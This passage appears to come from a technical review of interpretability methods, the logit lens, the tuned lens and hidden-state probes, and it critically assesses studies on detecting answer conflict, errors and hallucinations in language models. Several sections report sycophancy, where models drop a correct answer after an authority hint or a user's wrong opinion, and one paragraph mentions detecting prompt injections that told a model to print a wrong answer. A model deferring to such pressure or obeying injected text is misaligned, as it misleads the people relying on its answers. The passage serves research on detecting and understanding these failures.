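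The code names "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and "UseFieldNameByDefault" both begin with "Use" and may share a first token, so the researcher would have to look at later tokens, as with "New York" and "New Orleans".

The instability signal would probably miss the first pattern. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.13 nats, and the largest possible divergence would raise the signal to only 0.83. An ordinary choice between four equally likely words has an entropy of 1.39 before any divergence is added. The signal also uses only the highest value in the answer, so writing 48 twenty times would count no more than writing it once.

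## What does reading logits at every layer add?

When one answer dominates the output logits, those logits can't show whether another answer scored higher a few layers earlier. Researchers check this by converting the hidden state after every layer into logits and tracking each candidate's score across layers.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The method dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous blogger applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix to its earlier hidden states. The predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, so this "logit lens" seemed to show a prediction taking shape. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out what it does mathematically. The final logits of a model with $L$ layers depend on the state after any layer $l$ and on everything that later layers add to it:

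$$\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Bigl(h^{l} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L}(a^{j}+m^{j})\Bigr)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{l})$$

These are the logits the model would produce if it skipped its remaining layers. For two answers A and B, the gap between their lens logits is $(w_A - w_B)\cdot\mathrm{LN}(h^l)$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their rows of the unembedding matrix. Because this direction comes from the model's output weights, the lens is a linear probe that needs no labelled examples.

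Training applies the unembedding matrix only to the last hidden state, so earlier states don't have to make sense when decoded with it. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the final logits come to depend on that vector, but the lens leaves it out. Different layers also store information in different directions. A few entries of the hidden state can be enormous at some layers and ordinary at others, which distorts the normalisation.

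Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the average final probabilities. At most layers, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions. The average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens therefore strongly favours some tokens regardless of the text. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the one the model had just read.

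Their tuned lens corrects for these problems by transforming the hidden state before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the remaining layers usually add, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the directions used at layer $l$ into those used at the final layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. In Pythia 410M, the directions that most influenced the lens at layer 18 also tended to most influence the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

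The tuned lens's training target may make it less useful for studying conflict. If middle layers often contain a rival answer that later layers override, the lens can reduce its error by learning to ignore that answer.

Both lenses need the hidden state at every layer, so nobody can use them through a commercial interface. Their results are internal measurements expressed as token scores, even though they look like output logits. The same is true of the tuned-lens scores in the Apple study of image questions.

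### An answer that leads and then loses

In the earlier example, two opposing components contribute (5, −2, 0) and (−3, 3, 0) to the logits of tokens A, B and C. If we again assume a fixed normalisation scale, the final logits are (2, 1, 0) in either order, but a lens reading taken between the two contributions depends on which comes first.

| Where the components write | Lens reading in between | Final output |
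|---|---|---|
| (−3, 3, 0) at layer 5, (5, −2, 0) at layer 20 | B, 95% | A, 67% |
| (5, −2, 0) at layer 5, (−3, 3, 0) at layer 20 | A, 99% | A, 67% |
| Both at layer 20 | Neither contribution is visible | A, 67% |

In the first row, B has a large lead and then loses it. In the third row, the opposition is just as strong, but it takes place within one layer, so the lens doesn't show it.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a real case that looks like the first row. The prompts gave Llama 3.2 1B eight examples labelled "dog" or "cat", followed by a description of a dog to classify. At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for about 100% of the test items. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", this figure fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

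But every scored item was a dog, so a lens biased towards the word "dog" at those layers would also have scored 100%. The control prompts, which had balanced labels, give reason to suspect such a bias, because they also scored about 100% in the middle layers but ended at only 49%. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions removes any bias in the lens. That works for the difference between the conditions, but not for the claim that the middle layers contained the right answer. Scoring descriptions of cats at the same layers would test that claim.

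Liu also copied activations from the control runs into the misleading runs. Doing this at five layers recovered 89% of the gap in the probability of "dog". The misleading labels therefore act through these layers, regardless of what the middle layers encoded.

Belrose and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern using a score that corrects for a general preference for one label. They gave three models examples with wrong labels and read the answers with the tuned lens. Accuracy peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

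*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) offers better evidence, because it uses medical questions whose correct answer could be any of four letters. After each question, the researchers added a hint that a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong option. The hint cut accuracy from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, the hint made little difference to the lens readings until layer 28 of 42, where the probability of the correct letter fell sharply and the hinted letter overtook it. The crossover came at layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

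Trained probes gave the same result as the lens. Joswin and colleagues trained the probes to predict the correct letter on runs without a hint, then applied them to questions on which the hint had changed Gemma's answer. Their accuracy was above 90% before the crossover and about 5% after it, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The correct letter was therefore ahead at first, and the hinted letter then replaced it along the directions that the probes use.

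Joswin and colleagues call this the erasure of knowledge, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A probe trained on runs without hints may only detect the letter the model is about to write, and the model may still represent the correct letter in other directions. Testing this would require training a probe on the hinted runs.

### When the middle layers show no lead

A similar study found no such lead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, but placed the user's wrong opinion before the question. At each layer, they gave every option $x$ a score based on the lens logits of the four letters:

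$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{\ell_x - \min(\ell)}{\max(\ell) - \min(\ell)}$$

Without the opinion, the average score of the correct answer rose clearly in the later layers. With it, the correct answer did not gain a strong lead at any layer, and the two sets of curves separated around layers 16 to 19. The order of the prompt may explain the difference from the medical study. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an opinion that comes before the question can affect how the model processes it, but a hint that comes after can't. An average curve can also hide a lead that occurs on only some of the questions.

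Model size may also affect what the lens shows. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied agreement with users' false beliefs and compared the lens signal at its mid-layer peak with the signal at the last layer. The peak was 127% higher than the final value in Gemma-2-2B, but no higher in Llama 3.1 70B. A pattern found in small models may therefore be absent from larger ones, or the lens may fail to detect it there.

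The lens can also miss an influence until several layers after it begins. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the lens with activation patching, which copies the hidden state at one layer from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. Both methods indicate that the model retrieves its answer at layer 17, but patching shows the user's opinion affecting the eventual answer from about layer 12. For about five layers, the hidden state contained something that would change the answer but didn't yet appear in the answer tokens' scores. The same limit applies to the layerwise entropy of models trained on contradictory biographies.

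### Does a model suppress the right answer after reading a wrong one?

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, used the lens on answers that the model had not chosen. Each of 300 queries had a correct and an incorrect one-token answer. One query, for example, asked which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, with "911" as the correct answer and "999" as the wrong one. Marín appended each answer in turn and calculated a "commitment ratio" at every layer from the lens logits of the correct token, $\ell_+$, and the wrong token, $\ell_-$:

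$$\kappa = \frac{e^{\ell_+}}{e^{\ell_+} + e^{\ell_-}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the two tokens have equal scores. The ratio rose when the supplied answer was correct and fell when it was wrong.

| Model | Last layer, after the correct answer | Lowest value, after the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

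Marín interprets the fall to 0.08 as active suppression, in which the model retrieves the correct answer and then pushes its hidden state away from it. But the hidden state comes from the position of the supplied answer, so after "999" the model is predicting what follows "999" and no longer choosing between the two numbers. The lens may just repeat the token at that position, as it often did in BLOOM and OPT-125M.

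An echo would raise the ratio after a correct answer and lower it after a wrong one, which is what happened. We can also estimate how much of the fall an echo would explain. Suppose that the log-odds of the correct token, $\ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$, have two parts: an echo $e$ that favours the supplied token, and knowledge $k$ that favours the correct one. Then

$$\text{after the correct answer: } e + k \qquad\qquad \text{after the wrong answer: } -e + k$$

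After correct answers, the ratio reached between 0.77 and 0.90 about 80% of the way through the layers. Ratios of 0.90 and 0.08 give log-odds of 2.20 and −2.44, so $e$ is 2.32 and $k$ is −0.12. With 0.77 instead of 0.90, $k$ would be −0.62. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it gives no sign that knowledge of the correct answer counteracted the echo, which alone accounts for most or nearly all of the fall.

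The ratio also leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Marín writes that a ratio of 0.08 puts 92% of the intermediate probability on the wrong token, but this is 92% of the two tokens' combined probability. If "911" had a probability of 0.00001 and "999" had 0.000115, the ratio would also be 0.08, even though the lens would be giving nearly all the probability to other tokens.

Some controls could separate suppression from an echo. The ratio at the end of the question, before any answer appears, would show whether the model initially favoured the correct token. Appending an unrelated token would show whether the ratio still falls when neither candidate is there to echo. Marín's set also includes 52 neutral queries that don't involve a fact, and a similar fall on these would suggest an echo. However, the published curve for wrong answers pools all the queries.

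Marín also claims that suppression appears only above a certain model size, because Qwen2 1.5B showed no effect. This is weak evidence, since the probe result for Qwen2 comes from its "single valid layer", which suggests that the measurement failed at the others. The probes on the three larger models are more informative. They distinguished correct from incorrect supplied answers with 79–85% accuracy in the earlier and middle layers, so the hidden states may well encode that an answer is wrong, though that would not mean that the model suppresses the right one.

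### Do trajectories make better detectors?

If earlier layers hold useful signs of conflict, a detector that reads them should beat one that uses only the last layer. Few studies make that comparison directly.

Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens trajectories to detect prompt injections that told the model to print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each answer option at every layer of Pythia 12B and trained an outlier detector only on normal prompts. Its AUROC rounded to 1.00 on five of nine tasks and was between 0.64 and 0.81 on the others. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden state was, did at least as well on eight of the nine. They didn't compare either with a detector that used only the final probabilities, which might have been enough on tasks where the injection cut accuracy to zero.

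*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, March 2026) presents a detector for true-or-false questions. The detector tracks the logit-lens scores of six words (True, Yes, Correct, False, No and Incorrect) at every layer, averaging over each word's spellings. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 192 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a single hidden state. A small neural network uses these scores to predict whether a statement is true. Lee and Yoshinaga tested it on topics absent from its training data.

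| Model | Model's own answers | Classifier on one layer's hidden state | Classifier on lens trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The trajectories were nearly as informative as the hidden state at its best layer. They improved on the model's own answers by 23 percentage points for the smallest model, but by only 0.7 to 4.5 points for the others. Even these gains may not come from the earlier layers, because the classifier was trained on labelled statements, while the model's raw answers were not adjusted using any labels. Changing the threshold between the two answers could by itself improve a model that answers "True" too often. Training the same classifier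 on only the last layer's six scores would help show whether the earlier layers contribute, but this test is missing.

Lee and Yoshinaga also found that the losing words stayed closer to the winning ones when the model was wrong. This could reflect competition between answers, but the last layer alone might show that too, as a narrow margin.

*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares its method with output-based baselines. The method measures the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the final layer's. Its score combines how steady this similarity is in the earlier layers with how quickly it rises afterwards. The logit lens inspired the method, but the score uses no logits, so it can't identify a rival answer.

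Across six models and four question sets, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 1.4 to 8.4 points above the better of two entropy measures based on output probabilities. The largest gains were on Natural Questions, where Llama 8B reached 83.7, compared with 75.6 for the better entropy measure. These gains suggest that earlier layers help, but another test raises doubts about the explanation. On conversational questions with Qwen 7B, the steadiness score alone had an AUROC of 51.1 and the convergence score alone had 47.4, while the combination had 76.7. This can happen if the two scores' errors cancel out, but it is inconsistent with Bu and colleagues' description of each score as effective on its own.

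*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) reports a gain over last-layer confidence that a detector couldn't achieve in practice. On 32,453 predictions by Qwen3-0.6B, trajectories gave an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.778 for last-layer confidence. But each trajectory follows the rank of the true next token, which nobody knows while the model is writing, so the trajectory score already contains information about the answer it is supposed to judge. Even so, it did much worse than last-layer confidence when that confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.601 against 0.837).

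### Decoding the same state with a different matrix

The logit lens changes the hidden state and keeps the unembedding matrix. In October 2026, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did the reverse. They took the normalised last hidden state from one training checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and decoded it with the unembedding matrix from another. The margin between a correct answer and a wrong one is then

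$$m^{(t,s)} = z^{(t)}\cdot\bigl(w_{+}^{(s)} - w_{-}^{(s)}\bigr)$$

where $t$ is the checkpoint that supplied the state $z$, and $s$ is the checkpoint that supplied the matrix rows $w$ of the two answers. In ordinary use, $s$ and $t$ are the same.

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are". When the final checkpoint's unembedding matrix decodes the same state, "are" gets the higher logit. In a made-up example of how this can happen, the state is (1, 2) and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (0.4, −0.3), so the logit for "are" is 0.2 lower. If later training changes the difference between the rows to (0.4, 0.3), the logit for "are" becomes 1.0 higher for the same state.

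On a set of such sentences, the final matrix raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. But hidden states at different checkpoints may use different coordinates, so He and colleagues also rotated the final matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible. Accuracy then fell to 56.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gain therefore depends on how the coordinates line up, so it is not firm evidence that the hidden state contained the right verb and the earlier matrix failed to decode it.

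Two other results support that idea better. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the matrix from step 1,000 reduced the prediction error of states from step 256 by 1.50 nats. Even after the coordinates were matched, a matrix from another checkpoint did better in every language than the one from the state's own checkpoint. He and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B to predict whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. By step 512, the probe was almost perfect, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. No matrix from another intermediate checkpoint did better.

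The gap between the "is" and "are" logits measures a 4,096-entry state along only one direction, and at step 512 that direction isn't aligned with the one the probe found. A linear probe on the full set of logits could still recover the subject's number.

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model expresses comes partly from how fast the unembedding matrix learns. He et al. trained small models that differed only in this matrix's learning rate. With a lower rate, the gap took longer to close, but the final losses were nearly the same.

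The lag occurs mainly early in training. In Pythia, the unembedding matrix reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. After that, each state decodes best with the matrix from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one. An immature matrix is therefore unlikely to explain cases where a finished model encodes one answer and writes another.

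## Do probes on hidden states detect what logits miss?

Several studies report that a probe on hidden states detects something the logits don't show. But researchers often train the probe on labelled examples and compare it with a single number computed from the logits without training, such as entropy. The probe may then be much more accurate because of the training or the choice of number, even if the logits contain the same information.

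### Planted arithmetic errors

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report the widest gap. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and wrote out each solution as a conversation. In some copies, they replaced the answer to one step with a wrong one and carried the error into the later steps. The wrong answer was one too high, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, or the result of using the wrong operation (3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3) or the wrong percentage (75% instead of 25%).

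They tested four models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. For each of these five variants, they trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with a planted error from the correct versions, then compared the probes with six statistics of the text the model wrote next. In the formulas, $p_t$ is the next-token distribution at step $t$, $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are its two highest probabilities, $y_t$ is the token the model wrote, and $G$ is the number of tokens it wrote.

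| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Highest entropy | $\max_t H(p_t)$ |
| Average entropy | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_{t=1}^{G} H(p_t)$ |
| Average entropy of the first 20 tokens | $\frac{1}{\min(G,20)}\sum_{t=1}^{\min(G,20)} H(p_t)$ |
| Lowest top probability | $\min_t p_t^{(1)}$ |
| Average margin | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_{t=1}^{G}\bigl(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\bigr)$ |
| Average negative log-probability | $-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{t=1}^{G}\log p_t(y_t)$ |

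The probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, while the best of the six statistics did only modestly better than guessing. The last column shows how well the same probes predicted whether the error would make the final answer wrong. All figures are AUROCs.

| Model | Probe, planted error | Best logit statistic, planted error | Probe, spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
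| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B with written reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

### How much of the error is visible in the text

The planted error is part of the prompt, so a probe could partly rely on which numbers and units appear there. One of the study's results suggests that it can. Goel and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the prompt's tokens before the first layer, and a probe on that average reached an AUROC of about 0.91. At that point each vector depends only on its own token, so the average reflects only which tokens occur and how often. Goel and colleagues attribute the score to processing inside the network, but that can't be right because no layer has changed the vectors yet.

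They also point out that a probe on the last token alone scores 0.500 before the first layer and about 0.9 after it, and they conclude that the signal comes from computation. But if every prompt ends with the same token, the probe must score 0.500 before the first layer, and a single layer of attention could raise that score just by gathering information about the other tokens.

Visible cues probably don't fully explain the probe's accuracy. When the researchers left one kind of error out of the training data, the probe still detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.916. This is most impressive for answers that are one too high, which look much like correct answers. But the problems use numbers from fixed lists, so even here correct answers may be rounder than wrong ones. A text classifier trained on the same examples would show how much such cues contribute.

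The logit statistics also had two disadvantages. First, their direction was fixed, so they could score below chance when the effect went the other way. In Qwen3 4B with written reasoning, the highest entropy scored 0.308. Goel and colleagues call scores below 0.5 non-predictive, but reversing this one would give 0.692, and a trained classifier would have learned to reverse it. Second, the recorded value of the highest entropy may not have varied between prompts in either Llama model, since it scored exactly 0.500 on both tests.

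The other disadvantage is that all six statistics describe text written after the error, so they miss the most direct logit signal of a planted error. That signal is the probability the model assigns to the planted number while reading the prompt, which researchers can record if the model has open weights. If the model predicts 9, it should assign a low probability to a planted 6.

### Why detection did not predict failure

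Goel and colleagues emphasise that the probes detected errors but couldn't predict which ones would lead to a wrong answer. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they trained the probes only to detect errors and tested the prediction of failure only on prompts that contained one. A perfect detector would give all of those prompts a high score, so its scores would be little help in predicting which ones would fail. A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct might have done better.

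The definition of failure adds to the problem, because it counts an answer as spoiled only if it was right without the planted error and wrong with it. Without written reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the problems that had no planted error. So the comparison group, as the formula is written, consists mostly of problems the model got wrong even without the planted error.

On this test, one logit statistic did better than the probes. A narrow average margin predicted spoiled answers with an AUROC of 0.585 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.621 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.49 and 0.53 for the probes. The advantage is small and might not hold on new data, but it suggests that hidden states aren't always more useful than logits.

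Goel and colleagues also tried to remove errors by deleting the previous step and having the model rewrite it whenever the probe detected one. The share of problems on which the probe detected an error fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. In Qwen2.5 3B, the rewriting corrected 21 of 65 answers and made 16 others wrong. They take this as evidence that what the probe detects does not directly cause the wrong answers.

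However, the planted errors had lowered accuracy by only 4–8 percentage points, so even a perfect repair couldn't have raised it by much more than that. The rewriting also changed everything the model computed from the text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the direction that the probe found.

### Physics problems with irrelevant details

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, November 2026) found a much smaller gap. It introduces DECOY, a set of 155 families of physics problems. Each family contains four versions of one problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail. For example, one problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the area of the laboratory floor, and asks for the kinetic energy. The floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the answer is always 36 joules.

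A computer algebra program verifies that the detail can't affect the answer. It solves the governing equation for the answer, here $E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$, and checks that the solution doesn't contain the symbol for that detail. Some families instead state the same quantity in different units, and for these the program checks that the conversion is exact. Any change in the model's output between versions therefore can't be explained by a change in the correct answer.

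To measure that change, Mishra and colleagues calculate the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$ for each version. The sensitivity of a family is the largest drop from the base version $x_{\text{base}}$ to any other version $x_j$:

$$S = \max_{j}\bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x_{\text{base}}) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

They call a family sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5 nats, meaning the answer's probability fell to at most about 61% of its base value. They fixed this threshold before training any probes. Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions of the kinetic energy problem correctly, but its log-probability for 36 joules fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest.

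| Irrelevant detail | Labelled families | Sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A different physical quantity, such as a wall temperature | 35 | 34% |
| A quantity in the same units as the answer | 100 | 53% |
| The same quantity in other units | 5 | 100% |

The largest effects in the second group came from details that nearly matched the answer. In one problem, the correct torque is 6.928 newton-metres, and the prompt also mentions a separate system with a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 10.0 nats, from −45.5 in the base version to −55.6 when the irrelevant torque was 6.9.

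This example also shows a weakness of the label, since a family can count as highly sensitive when one negligible probability becomes even smaller. A log-probability of −45.5 is a probability of about $10^{-20}$, so the model would practically never write that answer in any version. Part of the reason the probability is so low may be that the researchers scored the string "6.928 N\*m", while Qwen wrote its units as "N.m".

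### A probe and a trained entropy baseline

Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which families were sensitive, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They trained it on 134 families, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 135. The probe did best at layer 18 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier trained on the entropy of the next-token distribution reached 0.727.

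Both methods were scored on 10,000 random resamples of the families. The probe's advantage was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The interval includes zero, so the probe may have no real advantage, but it also includes an advantage of 0.1, so the test doesn't show that the methods are equal. Because the interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, it would take around 1,400 families for the interval around a difference of 0.033 to exclude zero.

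The probe had two advantages over entropy. Its score comes from the best of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. The main probe also averaged the hidden states of all four versions, although a separately tuned probe on a single version did nearly as well, at 0.747. A classifier on the full log-probabilities might have beaten both the probe and the entropy.

The gap seems more likely to have closed because of the target than because the entropy classifier was trained. Sensitivity is a property of the output probabilities, so it is natural for another property of those probabilities to predict it, whereas Goel and colleagues' target was a property of the prompt. Training probably wasn't the cause, since AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the examples, and a logistic regression on one number can reverse that ranking but can't otherwise change it.

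It is also unclear whether the probe detects sensitivity specifically. A probe trained only to predict whether the model would answer correctly identified sensitive families with an AUROC of 0.766. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, the sensitivity probe scored 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.734. Shuffled labels should give about 0.5, so something other than the labels may be inflating the scores in that test.

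### Switching off the heads behind the sensitivity

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the components that let irrelevant details affect the answer. They chose 20 strongly sensitive families, switched off selected attention heads while Qwen read the prompt, and measured the sensitivity again. The recovery is the share of the original drop that disappears:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

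Switching off four heads in layer 16 gave an average recovery of 1.87, almost all of it from head 11. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02. Accuracy on 40 other families barely changed, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

A recovery of 1 would mean the drop had vanished. At 1.87, a drop of 2 nats becomes a rise of at least 1.74 nats, so the correct answer becomes more likely in every other version than in the base version. The heads clearly affect the sensitivity, but removing them reverses the effect instead of eliminating it. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama 3.1 8B or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

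This evidence concerns the heads, not the direction the probe reads. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of 30 stable families made only 37% of them sensitive, even at the highest strength. The direction is therefore at most part of what makes a family sensitive.

### When output confidence beats the probe

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting models' wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. One is a probe trained on the model's hidden states. The other is an untrained confidence score, the probability of the model's answer adjusted for its length. Of the seven models tested, the probe did slightly better than the confidence score in the two smallest and worse in the other five.

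| Model | Probe | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

The study's abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia 6.9B, which doesn't match these scores. The probes did worse even though their figures come from the best of five token positions.

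Probes and output scores can both be used before the model writes anything. A probe can read the hidden state after the last prompt token, and the model computes the logits for the first answer token from that same position. Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because they can flag a question this early and output scores can't, but the entropy baseline in the physics study used those first-token logits. The disadvantage of output scores at this stage is that they can't yet include the rest of the answer.

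The evidence for an early signal is also weak. In Pythia 1.4B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.663 before the first answer token to 0.580 four tokens later (p = 0.012). In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.630 to 0.601 (p = 0.038). These were the only declines among the seven models that were significant before correction for multiple tests. Neither survives the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, although Roy and colleagues write that the Pythia 1.4B result does.

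### Why steering corrected nothing

Roy and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers. They took the average difference between the hidden states for wrong and right answers, scaled it to six strengths, and added it at the best layer just before the model began to answer. This corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models.

The researchers suggest that the direction may accompany wrong answers without causing them, or that a change at one layer and one position may be the wrong way to use it. A simpler reason to expect little from this method is that they add the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the name of a particular river or film director. If the model doesn't know the answer, a general push towards right answers can't supply it. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so it probably didn't know many of the answers.

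Steering has worked better when the model had two answers available, as when Zhao and colleagues pushed Llama 3 8B towards answering from either its memory or a passage. The trivia result is therefore weak evidence about whether steering could resolve a conflict.

A rate of exactly zero is still surprising, because the team also tried random sampling, which should by itself turn a few wrong answers into right ones. It would help to know how often the steering changed the answer at all, since a fault in the intervention could also produce a rate of zero.

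### Adding hidden states to a trained baseline

A probe can score well by itself and still add little to what the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much a probe adds. They trained a baseline on the prompt, the answer's text, summary statistics of the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers, then added a hidden-state probe and recorded the change in AUROC.

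One task asked for the identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other used multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
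| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On the identifier task, the probe was strong by itself but added almost nothing, because most invented identifiers were already recognizable from their text. On the multiple-choice task, the hidden states added more. But Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues included the full explanation in the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the probability statistics and the sampled answers, the gain grew but the combined detector got worse. A weak baseline can make hidden states look more valuable than they are.

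The remaining gain could still come from information in the logits. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline included only a few probability statistics, such as entropy and the margin between the options. Li and colleagues did not test the full log-probabilities.

The gain also depends on what the probe predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, but improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make up an answer by 7.4 points over a classifier on the prompt's words. The paper's explanation is that hidden states must reflect the decision to refuse, because the model makes that decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may not represent. By the same reasoning, hidden states should be more useful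 for detecting a conflict that affects the model's choice than for detecting errors in general.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that log-probabilities added little to a hidden-state probe. The hidden states already contained much of the information about how likely the text was.

### Why a linear probe can miss a close contest

In image classification, predictors trained on logits have detected a model's mistakes better than hidden-state probes. In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) tried to predict when a transformer would misclassify an image. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on the highest final logits reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.610, compared with 0.577 for entropy and 0.542 for a linear probe on a hidden state. Guessing would score about 0.20, the share of images that the model got wrong. The classifier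 on the logits also beat the probe on the two other image sets.

Sorting probably explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier result that linear probes on the full logits and on the normalised last hidden state can draw the same distinctions. If the classifier's first input is always the highest logit and its second is always the runner-up, it can calculate the margin by subtraction. A linear probe on the hidden state can't do this, because it would first have to identify which classes have the highest logits.

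A linear probe on unsorted logits can fail to separate close contests from clear wins. For example, the top two logits are close in (5, 4, 0) and (4, 5, 0) but far apart in (9, 0, 0) and (0, 9, 0). Both pairs average to (4.5, 4.5, 0), so any linear score has the same average on both pairs and can't rank both close contests above both clear wins. Sorting the logits within each example makes the two groups separable, because the second logit is then 4 in the close contests and 0 in the clear wins.

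One way to look for conflict is to check whether the leading answers are nearly tied, whichever answers they are. A linear probe is poorly suited to this task even when the hidden state contains all the necessary information.

### When probes mislead

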